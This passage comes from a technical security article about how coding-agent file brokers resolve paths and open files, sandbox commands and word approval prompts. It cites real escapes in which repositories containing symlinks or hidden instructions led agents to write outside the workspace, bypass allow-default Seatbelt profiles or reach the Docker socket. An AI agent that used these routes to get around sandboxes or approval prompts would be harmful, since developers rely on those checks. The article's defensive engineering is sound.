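The dates also conflict. Wiz says Cursor released the link fix on 5 June, but Ravia says version 3.0 came out on 2 April and that Cursor confirmed on 1 June that this version contained the fix. Both name 3.0 as the fixed version, so users of 3.0 or later have the fix.

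The second flaw Ravia reported, CVE-2026-50548, involved the working directory of a terminal command rather than a link. The agent could choose that directory, and Cursor added whatever it chose to the places where the sandbox allowed writing. Cursor first rejected both reports, saying its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers, then reopened them after Ravia appealed to its security team.

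### What to do when a path doesn't resolve

The Filesystem server and Cursor both allowed access to a path when they failed to establish where it led. The safe rule is to refuse access when resolution fails. This rule needs one exception for new files, because an agent must be able to create them and a file that doesn't exist yet can't be resolved.

| Result of resolving the requested path | Decision |
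|---|---|
| It leads to a file inside the workspace | Apply the deny rules |
| It leads to a file outside | Refuse |
| There is no entry with that name | For a read, refuse. For a write, resolve the parent directory |
| The entry is a link whose target is missing | Refuse |
| Permission error, loop of links or any other failure | Refuse |

For a new file, the broker can check the directory that will hold it:

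1. Separate the final name from the rest of the path. Refuse if the name is empty, "." or "..".
2. Resolve the parent directory. If that fails for any reason, refuse.
3. Add the name to the resolved parent, and apply the containment check and the deny rules to the result.
4. Look for an existing entry at that path with a call that doesn't follow links, such as `lstat`. If it finds a link, refuse.
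5. Create the file at the resolved path with an option that makes the call fail if the name is already in use. This also covers a link that appears after step 4, which is a simple check-to-use race.

In the earlier example, `src/link` in Ana's project leads to `/srv/shared/lib`. If the agent asks to create `src/link/new.py`, the parent directory resolves to `/srv/shared/lib`, so the new file would be outside the project and the broker refuses. The parent of `src/new.py` resolves to a directory inside the project, so a request to create that file can go ahead.

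Step 4 needs `lstat` because the usual functions for checking whether a file exists follow links. If a link's target is missing, these functions report that no file exists, and the broker would treat the link's name as free.

Sometimes the parent directory is new as well, for example when an agent adds a package with several folders. The broker can then go up the path to the nearest existing directory, resolve it and check it. It should reject the path if the part that doesn't exist yet contains "..", and otherwise create the missing directories one at a time. A link with a missing target counts as an existing entry here too.

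Programming languages differ in how they handle missing paths. Node's `realpath` fails if any part of the path is missing. By default, Python's `resolve()` resolves as much as it can and returns the rest unchanged without an error, so the caller may not find out that the result is incomplete. The short function in UT Austin's slides uses this default but is still suitable for reading files, because it then checks that the result is an existing file. When a file must exist, `resolve(strict=True)` raises an error if it is missing.

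A function may not resolve links even if its name suggests that it does. An August 2026 advisory in the GCVE vulnerability database covers one such case in Smarty, a PHP template engine. Smarty's security check used an internal function called `_realpath()`, which only normalised the path as text, so a link placed in a trusted directory passed the check.

### Hard links, bind mounts and junctions

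A symbolic link can be resolved because it contains the path of its target. Other kinds of alias don't always contain one.

| Alias | What it does | Does resolving the path reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic link | Holds a path to a file or directory | Yes |
| Hard link | Gives one file a second name | No |
| Bind mount | Makes a directory or file appear in a second place | No |
| Windows junction | Redirects one directory to another | Only if the function handles junctions |

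On Linux and macOS, a directory entry connects a name to an inode, the record that holds the file's permissions and the location of its data. A hard link is another entry for the same inode. Both entries have equal status, so resolving one path doesn't lead to the other. If `notes.txt` in the workspace is a hard link to a private key, its canonical path is still inside the workspace, and even a correct containment check accepts it.

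Hard links are harder to plant than symbolic links. Git has no mode for them, so a clone can't contain one. Both names must also be on the same file system. Most Linux distributions stop users from creating a hard link to a file unless they own the file or can both read and write it. This restriction doesn't protect the developer's own files, because the agent normally runs as the developer. GCVE lists an attack outside coding agents, which it rates as complex, on software for the machine-learning format ONNX. In that case, a hard link bypassed a check and let an attacker read an arbitrary file.

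The operating system counts each file's names, so a broker can tell that a file has more than one, but not where the others are. Refusing every such file would cause false alarms in ordinary projects, since the package manager pnpm, for example, can hard-link installed packages from a central store. A more selective method is to record the device and inode numbers of the files the deny rules protect and compare them with those of the file the broker has opened. Together, these two numbers identify a file whatever its name. The broker needs to update its record regularly, because many programs save a file by writing a new one and renaming it over the old, which changes the inode number.

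If the broker writes directly into a hard-linked file, the change appears under both names. If it instead writes a new file and renames it over one of the names, the other name keeps the old contents.

A bind mount is a Linux feature that makes an existing directory or file appear at a second path. If an administrator mounts `/srv/payroll` at `data` inside the workspace, resolving symbolic links in `data/june.csv` leaves the path unchanged, because `data` is a directory and not a link. A deny rule for `/srv/payroll` therefore won't match it. Creating a bind mount normally takes administrator rights, so an attacker is less likely to have made one. More commonly, developers mount folders from their own machine into a container, and an agent that edits those folders is editing the originals.

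A broker can read the system's mount table at start-up and report any bind mounts inside the workspace. Checking for a change of device number isn't enough, because a bind mount from the same file system keeps the same number. Identity comparison works for a protected file that appears through a bind mount, but it is less reliable for a protected directory. The broker can compare each parent directory with the protected one, but if the mount exposes only a subfolder of the protected directory, the parents above the mount point belong to the workspace and none will match.

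Windows junctions redirect one directory to another on the same machine. They matter because an ordinary user can create them, whereas by default Windows lets only administrators create symbolic links unless the machine is in Developer Mode. Git has no file mode for junctions, so a junction probably comes from an installer or a command that the agent runs.

Unlike a hard link, a junction stores its target, and a function that gets the final path from Windows will follow it. A broker can miss a junction if it walks the path itself and tests each component for a symbolic link. Python's `islink` returns false for a junction, and the separate `isjunction` test was only added in Python 3.12. Node's equivalent of `islink` reports a junction as a symbolic link, so the same check can give different results in the two languages for the same directory.

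## Opening files without a gap between check and use

A broker can resolve a path correctly, apply every rule to it, and still open the wrong file because of a check-to-use race, also called TOCTOU (time of check to time of use).

### How a checked path goes wrong

Suppose the agent asks to read `src/data/config` in Ana's project, where `data` is an ordinary directory. A script that the agent started earlier is still running in the background.

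| Step | The broker | The background script |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Resolves the path to `/home/ana/project/src/data/config` | |
| 2 | Finds that it's inside the workspace and that no deny rule matches | |
| 3 | | Renames `data` and puts a link to `/srv/shared` in its place |
| 4 | Opens `/home/ana/project/src/data/config` | |
| 5 | Returns the contents of `/srv/shared/config` | |

The broker opened exactly the path it had approved. But a canonical path is still text, and at step 4 the kernel looks up every component again, including the new link. *Traversal-resistant file APIs* (Neil, 2025) shows the same sequence in Go. It also describes a race within a single lookup, in which a process moves a directory while the kernel is partway through a path containing "..", so the ".." leads somewhere else.

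Any function that checks a path and returns it as text leaves a gap between check and use. The Go library *filepath-securejoin* describes its original function as "fundamentally unsafe" for this reason and points new users to a different interface.

To exploit the race, an attacker has to change the workspace while the broker is working. A coding agent makes that easy, because any shell command, build script or MCP server running as the developer can do it. A sandbox doesn't help if it lets commands create links inside the workspace, as Cursor's did. The attacker can have seconds or minutes if the broker checks a path, asks the user for approval and opens the file after the user agrees.

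### Why checking again didn't settle it

*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) examines whether checking more often is enough, for an older version of the problem. Some Unix programs run with their owner's privileges, often the administrator's, no matter who starts them. Before such a program opens a file for a user, it has to find out whether that user may read it. It can check with the Unix call `access`, but it then opens the file with a separate call, `open`.

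Dean and Hu proved that no sequence of these calls is safe if the program can check permission only through the path, no call both checks the file and returns a fixed reference to it, and the attacker can win every race. In their proof, the attacker puts a permitted file in place before each check and the forbidden file in place before every other call. Every check then applies to the permitted file and every other call applies to the same forbidden file, so the program has no inconsistency to detect.

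One solution is to stop assuming that the attacker wins every race. The program calls `access` and `open` once, then repeats the pair *k* times, checking each time that it has opened the same file. For the attack to succeed, every `access` must reach the permitted file and every `open` the forbidden one, so the attacker has to win a race in each of the 2*k* + 1 gaps between the 2*k* + 2 calls. If the races are independent and the attacker wins each with probability *p*, the attack succeeds with probability about *p*^(2*k*+1). With *k* = 7 and *p* = 0.1, that is 10^-15.

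They also measured how often an attack won a single race. On a Linux machine with one processor, the attack succeeded once in 1.5 million attempts. On a Solaris machine with two processors, it succeeded 117,573 times in a million attempts, because the attacker's program could run at the same time as the victim's. Developers' machines now have several processor cores, so the Solaris result is more relevant.

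Borisov, Johnson and colleagues replied in 2005 with a paper also called *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*. They slowed the victim program's file lookups by making it wait for the disk, and used a side effect of each lookup to tell when the next call had begun. The table shows the number of successful attacks in 100 trials.

| System | *k* = 7 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 98 | 22 | 83 |
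| Solaris | 100 | 83 | Not tested |
| FreeBSD | 92 | 100 | Not tested |

The Linux figure is higher at 1,000 repetitions than at 100, probably because the researchers made the lookups much slower for that test. Putting the victim's calls in random order didn't help much either. With *k* = 100, the attack still succeeded in 19 to 88 of 100 trials, depending on the system. Cai, Gui and Johnson (2009) later broke another probabilistic defence, published in 2008, and advised programmers to use provably secure methods.

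These rates come from machines with spinning disks and would differ on a modern laptop, but the flaw in Dean and Hu's reasoning still applies. They treated *p* as a small number that an attacker could do little to change, and Borisov and colleagues raised it close to 1.

If one kernel call both confirms that the lookup stays inside the workspace and returns a reference to the file it found, there is no gap to attack and the proof no longer applies.

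### Using a handle instead of a path

A file handle, which Unix calls a file descriptor, is a number that a process receives when it opens a file. The handle keeps referring to that file even if another process renames the file or puts a link in its place. Snyk's *Safe Path Handling* recommends using the handle instead of the path for every later operation.

A safe broker opens the workspace directory when the session starts, keeps the handle, and looks up every requested path relative to it. In the pseudocode below, `open_beneath` is a kernel or library call that fails if the lookup leaves the directory, and `create_new` fails if the name is already in use.

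```
at the start of the session:
    root = open_directory(workspace)

open_existing(path):
    refuse if a deny rule matches path
    file = open_beneath(root, path, read-only)
    refuse if file is not an ordinary file
    refuse if a deny rule matches file
    return file

open_parent(path):
    split path into parent and name
    refuse if name is empty, "." or ".."
    dir = open_beneath(root, parent, directory)
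    refuse if a deny rule matches dir, or the entry "name" in dir
    return dir, name

read(path):
    file = open_existing(path)
    return the contents of file

create(path, text):
    dir, name = open_parent(path)
    file = create_new(dir, name)
    write text to file

replace(path, text):
    old = open_existing(path)
    dir, name = open_parent(path)
    refuse if the entry "name" in dir is a link, or is not old
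    temp = create_new(dir, a random name)
    write text to temp
    rename temp to name, within dir

delete(path):
    dir, name = open_parent(path)
    remove the entry "name" from dir

on any error: refuse, and do not retry by path
```

To read a file, the broker can open it first and check it afterwards, because nothing reaches the model until the checks pass. But opening can itself cause problems. A named pipe can make the broker wait indefinitely for another process, and opening some devices has side effects, such as rewinding a tape in Dean and Hu's example. On Linux, the `O_PATH` flag returns a handle that identifies an object without opening its contents. The broker can inspect the object through this handle and, if it is an ordinary file, reopen it through the same handle.

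On Unix, `create_new` creates a file by calling `open` with the flags `O_CREAT` and `O_EXCL`. This call also fails on a link whose target is missing, so the broker no longer needs the separate `lstat` check from the previous section.

Programs usually overwrite a file by opening it with a flag that empties it. If the broker does this before applying its rules, the contents are lost even if it then refuses the write. The pseudocode instead writes a new file and renames it over the old one, which replaces a symbolic link rather than following it. The broker should also copy the old file's permissions, or an executable script will stop being executable. A small race remains because another process can change the directory entry just before the rename. The broker would then replace the wrong entry, but only under that one name in the directory it holds open.

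Deleting a file also acts on a name in a directory, so deleting a link leaves its target alone. Go tests its own library for this behaviour. Linux has no call that deletes a file through its handle, so deleting has the same small race as replacing. Deleting a directory tree is more dangerous, because a program that follows a link on the way down will delete files elsewhere. The broker should open each subdirectory relative to its parent's handle and refuse to follow links.

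A handle guarantees which file the broker has, but the file can still move or change. If another process moves a directory out of the workspace while the broker has a handle to it, the broker will keep writing to it. Another process can also edit a file's contents while the broker holds the file open and the user considers a request.

### Forbidden files inside the workspace

Like any containment check, `open_beneath` accepts a forbidden file if it is inside the workspace, such as the `.env` file where many projects keep passwords. The broker therefore still needs its deny rules, and must now apply them to an open file as well as to a path.

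A broker needs two ways to match a rule to an open file. The first is to compare device and inode numbers, as it does for hard links. The second is to get the handle's current path from the operating system, through `/proc/self/fd` on Linux, and match the rule against that. Rules with a pattern such as `*.pem` need the path because they may cover files that the broker has never recorded. For a denied directory, the broker can open the path one component at a time and compare the device and inode numbers of each directory it passes through with those of the denied directory.

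A protected file that doesn't exist yet has no identity to compare, so `open_parent` has to match the name the agent wants to create. Settings files often don't exist yet. Cohen (2026) reports in *the hook was already in the workspace* that Cursor ran commands from a project settings file that the agent could write, a flaw fixed in version 3.0.0.

### The Linux calls

Unix systems have long had `openat`, which opens a path relative to a directory handle. It doesn't confine the lookup to that directory, because the kernel ignores the handle if the path is absolute, and both ".." and links can lead outside. Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, which takes extra flags that restrict how the kernel resolves the path. The *openat2(2)* page in the Linux man-pages defines these flags.

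| Flag | What the kernel refuses | Use in a broker |
|---|---|---|
| `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | Any lookup that leaves the starting directory, and every absolute path or absolute link | Always |
| `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` | The special links in `/proc` that lead directly to an object | Always |
| `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` | A symbolic link anywhere in the path | Where the project has no links that the agent needs |
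| `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` | Crossing a mount point, including a bind mount | Unless the project contains a mount that the agent needs |
| `O_NOFOLLOW` (an older flag) | A symbolic link as the last component only | As an extra check on the last component |

`RESOLVE_BENEATH` rejects absolute links, even when the target is in the workspace. If Ana's project contains a link to `/home/ana/project/lib`, the kernel won't follow it, but a relative link to the same directory works. The flag also rejects a path that leaves the workspace and comes back in, so `src/link/../config` from the earlier example fails at `link`.

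`RESOLVE_BENEATH` doesn't detect bind mounts, because a directory mounted inside the workspace counts as beneath it. A broker should therefore normally add `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`. Neither flag detects hard links, so the broker still needs the identity comparison to catch them.

The related flag `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats the starting directory as the root of the file system. An absolute link to `/etc/passwd` then leads to `etc/passwd` inside the workspace. This is useful for a program that works on a container's files, but a broker that uses the flag could return a different file from the one the link names, without any error.

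When `openat2` fails, the error code indicates why. `EXDEV` means that the path would have left the allowed directory or crossed a mount, and `ELOOP` means that it contained a forbidden link. `EAGAIN` means that the kernel couldn't verify that a ".." component had stayed inside the directory, perhaps because another process was moving directories. After `EAGAIN`, the broker may repeat the same restricted call a few times, then refuse the request if it still fails. If the kernel is too old to have `openat2`, the broker should walk the path itself one handle at a time or refuse the request. It should never use an ordinary `open` instead.

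### Other systems and languages

Go has had a ready-made version since release 1.24. Its `os.Root` type holds a handle to a directory, and its methods reject any name that would lead outside, whether through ".." or a link. Links that stay inside work normally. As a rule of thumb, Neil suggests that code joining a fixed directory to a name from outside should probably use `os.Root`. He notes that it doesn't block bind mounts, because creating one takes administrator rights, and that it can be slow for paths with many components.

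Go's `os.Root` also had a flaw that let an attacker reach a directory outside the root and, in some circumstances, the files in it. It opened each component with `O_NOFOLLOW`, assuming that this would stop the kernel from following symbolic links. But if the name ends in a slash, as in `f/`, the kernel still follows `f`. A 2026 correction to Go's `os` package fixed the flaw, which is listed as CVE-2026-39822. The fix is on the Go 1.27 release branch, so anyone building a broker with an older release should confirm that its branch also has the fix.

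The most popular Rust library for this purpose is cap-std, according to a commenter on freddyb's forum post about Neil's article. cap-std's `Dir` type works much like `os.Root`. A program can open files only through a `Dir` it already holds, and on Linux the library uses `openat2` when the kernel supports it.

| Platform | Opening relative to a handle | What confines the lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Linux 5.6 or later | `openat2` | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` |
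| FreeBSD 13 or later | `openat` | `O_RESOLVE_BENEATH`, which is equivalent |
| macOS | `openat` | `O_NOFOLLOW_ANY` refuses all links. The broker must reject ".." itself |
| Windows | `NtCreateFile` with a root directory | The broker must check for links and junctions itself |
| Go | `os.Root` | The library |
| Rust | cap-std's `Dir` | The library |
| Python | `os.open` with `dir_fd`, except on Windows | The broker must open one component at a time |
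| Node.js | Nothing built in | Nothing built in |

On Windows, a program can also open a file and then get its final path with `GetFinalPathNameByHandle`. According to Neil, an open handle to the workspace directory also prevents other processes there from renaming or deleting the directory.

The gap in Node.js matters most, since many MCP servers run on it. Neil warns that even `os.Root` remains open to races when a Go program runs on Node's file functions. A broker written for Node can reasonably pass file requests to a small helper program in Go or Rust, use a native add-on that calls `openat2`, or run its file tools inside an operating-system sandbox. To read a file on Linux, it can also open the file first and check its path under `/proc/self/fd` before returning anything. That doesn't work for creating or emptying a file, because the harm is done as soon as the call succeeds.

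### Why commands and MCP servers need a sandbox

These measures protect only the files the broker opens itself. Shell commands and MCP servers need an operating-system sandbox, whose restrictions also apply to every process they start.

Landlock is a Linux kernel feature that lets an ordinary process permanently restrict its own access to files. The process lists the directories it needs and the operations it needs there, such as reading or creating files, then tells the kernel to enforce the list on the process and its children. To sandbox a command, the broker starts a small program that applies these limits before running the command. An attacker can't use a symbolic link to reach a file outside the listed directories, because the kernel checks the file that the link leads to.

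Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system. The view starts empty, and Bubblewrap mounts only the directories on its list, some of them read-only. If Ana's `/srv/shared` isn't on the list, that path doesn't exist for the command, and a link to it doesn't resolve. Bubblewrap can also block the command's network access.

On macOS, most agents use Seatbelt. According to Chromium, which also uses it, a Seatbelt policy is a declarative program that specifies which resources a process and its children may use. The kernel checks each operation against the policy's allow and deny rules. Developers usually apply a policy with `sandbox-exec`, which Apple has deprecated but still ships.

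| Sandbox | How to forbid one file inside an allowed workspace |
|---|---|
| Landlock | Grant access to the other files and folders separately, because a rule can only add access |
| Bubblewrap | Mount an empty file over it |
| Seatbelt | Add a deny rule for its path |

A broker that allows the whole workspace in Landlock leaves `.env` readable to every command, even if its own Read tool blocks the file. With bubblewrap, a hard link to the file elsewhere in the workspace would still give access to its contents. Deny rules therefore need a test for each route to the file.

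MCP servers need the same treatment, ideally with a separate policy for each server. Huang and colleagues confirmed a case only if a sandbox stopped the attack, so their 150 confirmed cases don't show how often sandboxes succeed.

### A profile that allowed whatever it didn't list

Antigravity is Google's coding agent and editor. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, examined build 1.15.8 and found that its Seatbelt policy began with `(allow default)`, which permits everything that a later rule doesn't deny. To be safe, the policy needed to deny every dangerous operation that macOS offers. It left at least one allowed, which Lisichkin, a researcher at the security company Pillar, used to run commands outside the sandbox with all of the user's rights.

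Apple had restricted a similar escape in 2023, but its changes depended on blocking operations that this policy still allowed, so they didn't help here. The fix is to begin the policy with `(deny default)` and add what the agent needs. Trail of Bits' *seatbelt sandboxer*, a guide to writing such policies, starts with that line and a few operations that every process requires. With this approach, programs fail until the developer has found everything they use.

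The attack worked only with Antigravity's Secure Mode off, the terminal sandbox on, and the agent set to run commands without asking. Secure Mode is on by default, which limited how many users were exposed. Google accepted the report as valid but lowered its severity because the user would have to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. But developers trust unfamiliar repositories as part of their work, and someone who has turned on a sandbox might reasonably stop approving each command. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* says that Google didn't patch the flaw, and Pillar's status table lists no fixed version.

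### A Docker service within reach

Docker runs programs in containers, which are isolated environments with their own files. The `docker` command sends requests to a background service through a Unix socket, a special file that local programs use to communicate. On Linux, this service normally runs as the administrator and can give a container access to any directory on the machine. Anyone who can use the socket can therefore act as the administrator. AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) describes a tool for confining agents that gave them access to this socket by default until July 2026, when its developer made access optional and added a warning.

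In *One Docker socket to rule them all* (2026), Lisichkin tested what this means for Codex, Cursor and Google's Gemini CLI, whose policies do begin by denying everything. On Macs with Docker Desktop installed, all three agents could reach the Docker service when network access was turned on in the sandbox. The service runs outside the sandbox, so an agent could use it to read and change the user's whole home directory. Lisichkin demonstrated this by adding a line to a start-up file.

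The three vendors received nearly the same report and responded differently:

| Product | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Cursor | Rated it high severity and fixed it in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | Paid for the report but classed it as informational, without a CVE |
| Gemini CLI | Said that its documentation already describes the risk |

NVD's *CVE-2026-73218 Detail* is the official record of the Cursor flaw. Lutra Security's *Cursor* (2026) lists the CVE as published on 11 August 2026, with a severity of 7.7 out of 10. According to the NVD record, the Dev Containers command-line tool must also be installed, a condition Lisichkin doesn't mention. Pillar's overview, *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* by Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), marks the Docker issue as fixed, but only Cursor's advisory supports that.

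OpenAI argues that Codex now blocks Unix sockets unless the user's profile explicitly allows one. In his test, Lisichkin turned on network access and needed no separate permission for the socket. The permissions may have changed between his test and OpenAI's reply, which refers to the "current" model. A Codex user who turns on network access should therefore confirm that the Docker socket is unreachable.

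The safest repair is to block the socket completely. Allowing it and filtering the requests is much harder. For example, GCVE's *GHSA-3f9v-226v-2qc9* (2026) describes a Docker Desktop filter meant to stop containers from gaining access to the socket. A request can specify that access in two fields, but the filter inspected only one. Blocking also has to cover every setting that could restore access to the socket. The guide *developer machine sandboxing* warns that Claude Code's `allowUnixSockets` option can do this. On Linux, early versions of Landlock couldn't stop a process from connecting to a socket file, so a broker using them needs an additional control.

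Some agents need Docker, for example to run a project's tests. Docker recommends giving the agent its own Docker service inside a small virtual machine, which has its own kernel. The company sells a product that does this, but the reasoning is sound, because a request to that service can't reach the developer's files unless someone shares them with the virtual machine.

Copying results back out also needs care. Imperva's *CopyEscape* reports a flaw (CVE-2026-17106) in Docker's copy command that let a malicious container write files outside the folder the user had chosen. Docker confirmed that the flaw also affected the copy command for its agent sandboxes. Instead of relying on such a command, a broker can write each returned file with the `create` operation above.

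### Tests for a broker

A test for races shouldn't depend on chance timing. Dean and Hu saw no successful attacks in their first experiments, although the program was vulnerable. A better test pauses the broker between its check and its next file operation, makes the attacker's change, and lets the broker continue. Each test should put recognisable text in the file that the agent must not reach, then confirm that no reply contains the text and that the file hasn't changed.

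| Test | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Replace a directory in the path with a link to an outside directory during the pause | The broker refuses or uses the original file |
| Request an outside file through a link at the start, middle or end of the path, and an outside directory through a link with a trailing slash | Refusal |
| Create a file where a link with a missing target already exists | Refusal, and no new file at the target |
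| Request a denied file in the workspace by its own name, through a link and through a hard link | Refusal each time |
| Make a directory in the path unreadable | Refusal, with no second attempt by name |
| Delete a link, then a directory containing a link | The links' targets remain unchanged |
| Read an outside file and a denied file from a shell command and from an MCP server | The sandbox blocks each attempt |
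| Connect to the Docker socket from inside the sandbox | The connection fails |
| Use a relative link between two project folders, create a file in a new folder and run the build | Everything works |

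## What an approval prompt must show

A broker can leave a decision to the user by pausing the agent, describing the request and carrying it out only if the user agrees. If the description is incomplete or wrong, the user may approve something other than what the broker does. For example, if Ana approves an edit to `notes.json`, and that name is a link to her shell's start-up file, the broker changes a file she didn't agree to change.

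A misleading approval prompt is a separate fault from following the symbolic link. MITRE's catalogue lists this fault as CWE-451, a user interface that misrepresents critical information, and Wiz used that label in its GhostApproval study.

### What six assistants displayed

The six assistants differed in what they showed the user and in when they changed the file.

| Product | What the user saw | When the file changed | Status in July 2026 |
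|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button | Before the user could decide | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 (CVE-2026-12958) |
| Augment | Nothing | Immediately | Acknowledged, no fix |
| Claude Code | A question that named the link | After approval | Report rejected, but current versions warn |
| Cursor | The change, under the link's name | After approval | Fixed in 3.0 (CVE-2026-50549) |
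| Google Antigravity | A permission dialog with the link's path | After approval | Fixed on 22 May, CVE pending |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | Before the buttons appeared | Acknowledged, no fix |

Amazon Q and Windsurf wrote the change to disk before showing the buttons, so better wording wouldn't have helped their users. An undo button is enough for a bad edit to source code, but not for a file that grants someone a login, because the attacker can use the access before the user clicks.

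OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) attributes the Amazon flaw to missing validation of symbolic links and scores it 8.5 out of 10. The score classifies user interaction as passive, meaning the user doesn't have to override any protection. Amazon's language server, the background program behind its editor plugins, normally updates itself, and reloading the editor triggers the update. Cursor's CVE number also covers the failed path resolution described earlier.

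The Hacker News' *GhostApproval Symlink Flaws Could Let Malicious Repos Run Code* (2026) advises against using Augment or Windsurf on an untrusted repository, which is sensible until the vendors name a fixed version. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in a real attack.

Adversa AI's *SymJack* (2026) found that six command-line agents didn't check shell copy commands as file writes, so a user could approve a harmless-looking copy that overwrote the agent's own settings.

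### Does trusting a directory settle the matter?

Anthropic's defence was that the user had trusted the directory and approved the edit. The first point has some merit, because a developer who lets an agent run a project's tests is running the project's code. If there is no sandbox, that code can change a start-up file without a symbolic link or an approval prompt, so a misleading edit prompt adds little danger. A misleading prompt matters much more to someone who refuses commands and only lets the agent edit files, because the prompt is then their main protection.

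Wiz replied that consent needs accurate information. A user who sees the wrong file name has formally consented but had no chance to judge the risk.

The two parts of Anthropic's argument are also hard to reconcile. If trusting the directory were enough, Claude Code wouldn't need to request approval for the edit. Because it does, the user's decision should depend on what the prompt shows. In November, 송 (2026) reported a similar objection in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, from a researcher who had examined Claude Code's VS Code extension. Anthropic reportedly answered that the prompt was a sufficient safeguard and that the details in it weren't part of the security control. But users who can't rely on those details can't tell which requests to refuse. 송's article draws on two security news sites, so Anthropic may have put its position more carefully than this.

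Other vendors have differed on whether an attack that needs the user's approval counts as a vulnerability. Google and OpenAI declined Adversa's reports because the user approves the copy, and Google described the attack as users attacking themselves. Yet Google had already fixed the Antigravity flaw that Wiz reported, which also needed an approval. In AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), Amazon treated the first flaw as a vulnerability even though it let a project's configuration files run commands automatically only if the user had trusted the workspace. Amazon fixed it in version 1.65.0.

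When users decide to trust a directory, they also know little about what it will contain later. The researcher in 송's article gives the example of an attacker who takes over a colleague's account and commits a symbolic link to a shared repository. The next time Ana synchronises her copy, the link arrives in a folder she trusted months ago.

Users also have little choice when they first decide whether to trust a project. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026) describes other reports that Anthropic and Microsoft declined, citing the trust prompt. Gal Weizman of Forever Security, who wrote up that research, said that an agent is unusable in an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'". He had an interest in the dispute because the vendors had declined his own reports, but he describes the choice correctly.

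Anthropic has limited what trusting a directory permits. According to Digital Matters' *Claude Code Permission Modes* (2026), Claude Code now ignores a project setting that would turn off its permission prompts. This is hard to reconcile with the view that trusting a directory means accepting everything in it.

Part of the disagreement is about what a bug bounty programme pays for. Anthropic told Adversa that its programme excluded links used to get around permission prompts, but the researcher in November said that the public guidelines contained no such exclusion. The text may have changed between May and November. A flaw can still harm users even if the programme doesn't pay for reports of it.

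### When Claude Code began to warn

On 7 July 2026, Anthropic told Wiz that the dialog for the Edit and Write tools had warned about symbolic links since version 2.1.32. That version came out on 5 February, nine days before Wiz filed its report. Results from outside tests of later versions are less clear-cut.

| Source | Version | Request | What the prompt showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement to Wiz | 2.1.32 | Edit or write | A warning about the link |
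| Wiz | 2.1.42 | Edit | The link's name only |
| Adversa AI | 2.1.114 and 2.1.128 | Shell copy | No sign of the real target |
| Adversa AI | 2.1.129 | Shell copy | Warnings, some without the real target |
| Wiz | 2.1.173 and later | Write to a sensitive file | A warning, after resolving the link |
| 송 | VS Code extension 2.1.322 | Write | The path as requested, with no target |

Adversa's results are compatible with Anthropic's statement, because Adversa tested shell copies and the statement covers only Edit and Write. Wiz's result is harder to reconcile with the statement, because Wiz lists 2.1.42 as affected and shows an edit prompt that names only the link. The February warning may have covered only some targets, or Wiz may have tested an older version and listed the one that was current when it filed the report.

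Wiz's article doesn't make clear which target the prompt hid. It quotes Claude Code as calling the file a link to the Claude settings file in one place and a link to a zsh configuration file in another. It also attributes the zsh sentence, word for word, to Augment. If the link in the Claude Code test led to settings inside the project, a warning designed for files outside the project might not have appeared.

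It is also unclear whether the outside reports caused any of the changes. Anthropic credits the February warning to an internal review. Adversa says Anthropic "quietly hardened" the approval process a few weeks after rejecting its report, but the timing alone doesn't show that the report prompted the change.

According to Adversa's summary, the newer prompt displays the real destination, but in its detailed comparison, the warning for a project's MCP configuration in 2.1.129 still gave the link's path. For a private SSH key, the prompt showed the sensitive directory only in the option to always allow access to it, so someone who clicked the default "Yes" could easily miss it.

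Users of the command-line version should have 2.1.173 or later. The VS Code extension has more than 30 million installations. 송 reports the researcher's claim that version 2.1.322 of the extension still hides a link's target, and that Anthropic closed the report as informative. Anthropic's documentation says that Edit and Write refuse a path that is itself a link. That doesn't necessarily conflict with the researcher's claim, because the link in the researcher's example was a folder earlier in the path.

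The researcher suggests that, until the extension changes, users run `realpath` on the displayed path and refuse the request if the result is outside the workspace. This helps, but few people will do it for every prompt, and the result can be out of date by the time they click.

### The contents of a sound prompt

In Ana's project, `src/link` leads to `/srv/shared/lib`. If the broker asks at all about an edit through that link, the prompt could look like this:

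```
Change a file OUTSIDE the workspace?

Requested path:   src/link/config
File to change:   /srv/shared/lib/config
Workspace:        /home/ana/project

- timeout = 30
+ timeout = 60

[Refuse]   [Allow this change once]
```

Ana can use the requested path to connect the prompt to what the agent has been doing, and the difference between the first two paths reveals the link. The heading tells her that the file is outside the project, so she doesn't have to compare long paths. A warning is of limited use if it omits the link's target. Adversa found that GitHub's Copilot CLI warned about links that led outside the project but displayed the link's location instead of its target.

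"Inside the workspace" can also be falsely reassuring, because the agent's settings and Git's data are often there. The heading should therefore show when a file is protected, wherever it is. The question itself should include the target, so that the user sees it whichever answer they choose.

The broker has to write all this from its own resolution of the path. In Wiz's tests the model sometimes identified the real target, but a prompt can't depend on that, and an injected instruction could influence the model's description. A file name can also contain control characters that move the cursor or hide text in a terminal, so the broker should display those characters as visible codes.

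The user must be able to see the whole change. If it is too long for the screen, the approval button can stay inactive until the user scrolls to the end. Claude Code applies a similar rule in its list of recently blocked requests. According to Anthropic, since 30 October 2026 users have been unable to approve a request from that list if they can't read it in full, for example because the terminal is too short to show it.

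A prompt for a shell command should show the complete command, its working directory, and the resolved destination of any copy, move or redirection that the broker recognises. The broker will never recognise all of these operations. For example, Anthropic's release notes for 9 November record that `/bin/cp` now gets the same path checks as `cp`, which means the two were previously checked differently even though they run the same program. When the broker can't predict a program's effects, the prompt should list the directories the sandbox lets that program change.

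### Tying the approval to the file and its contents

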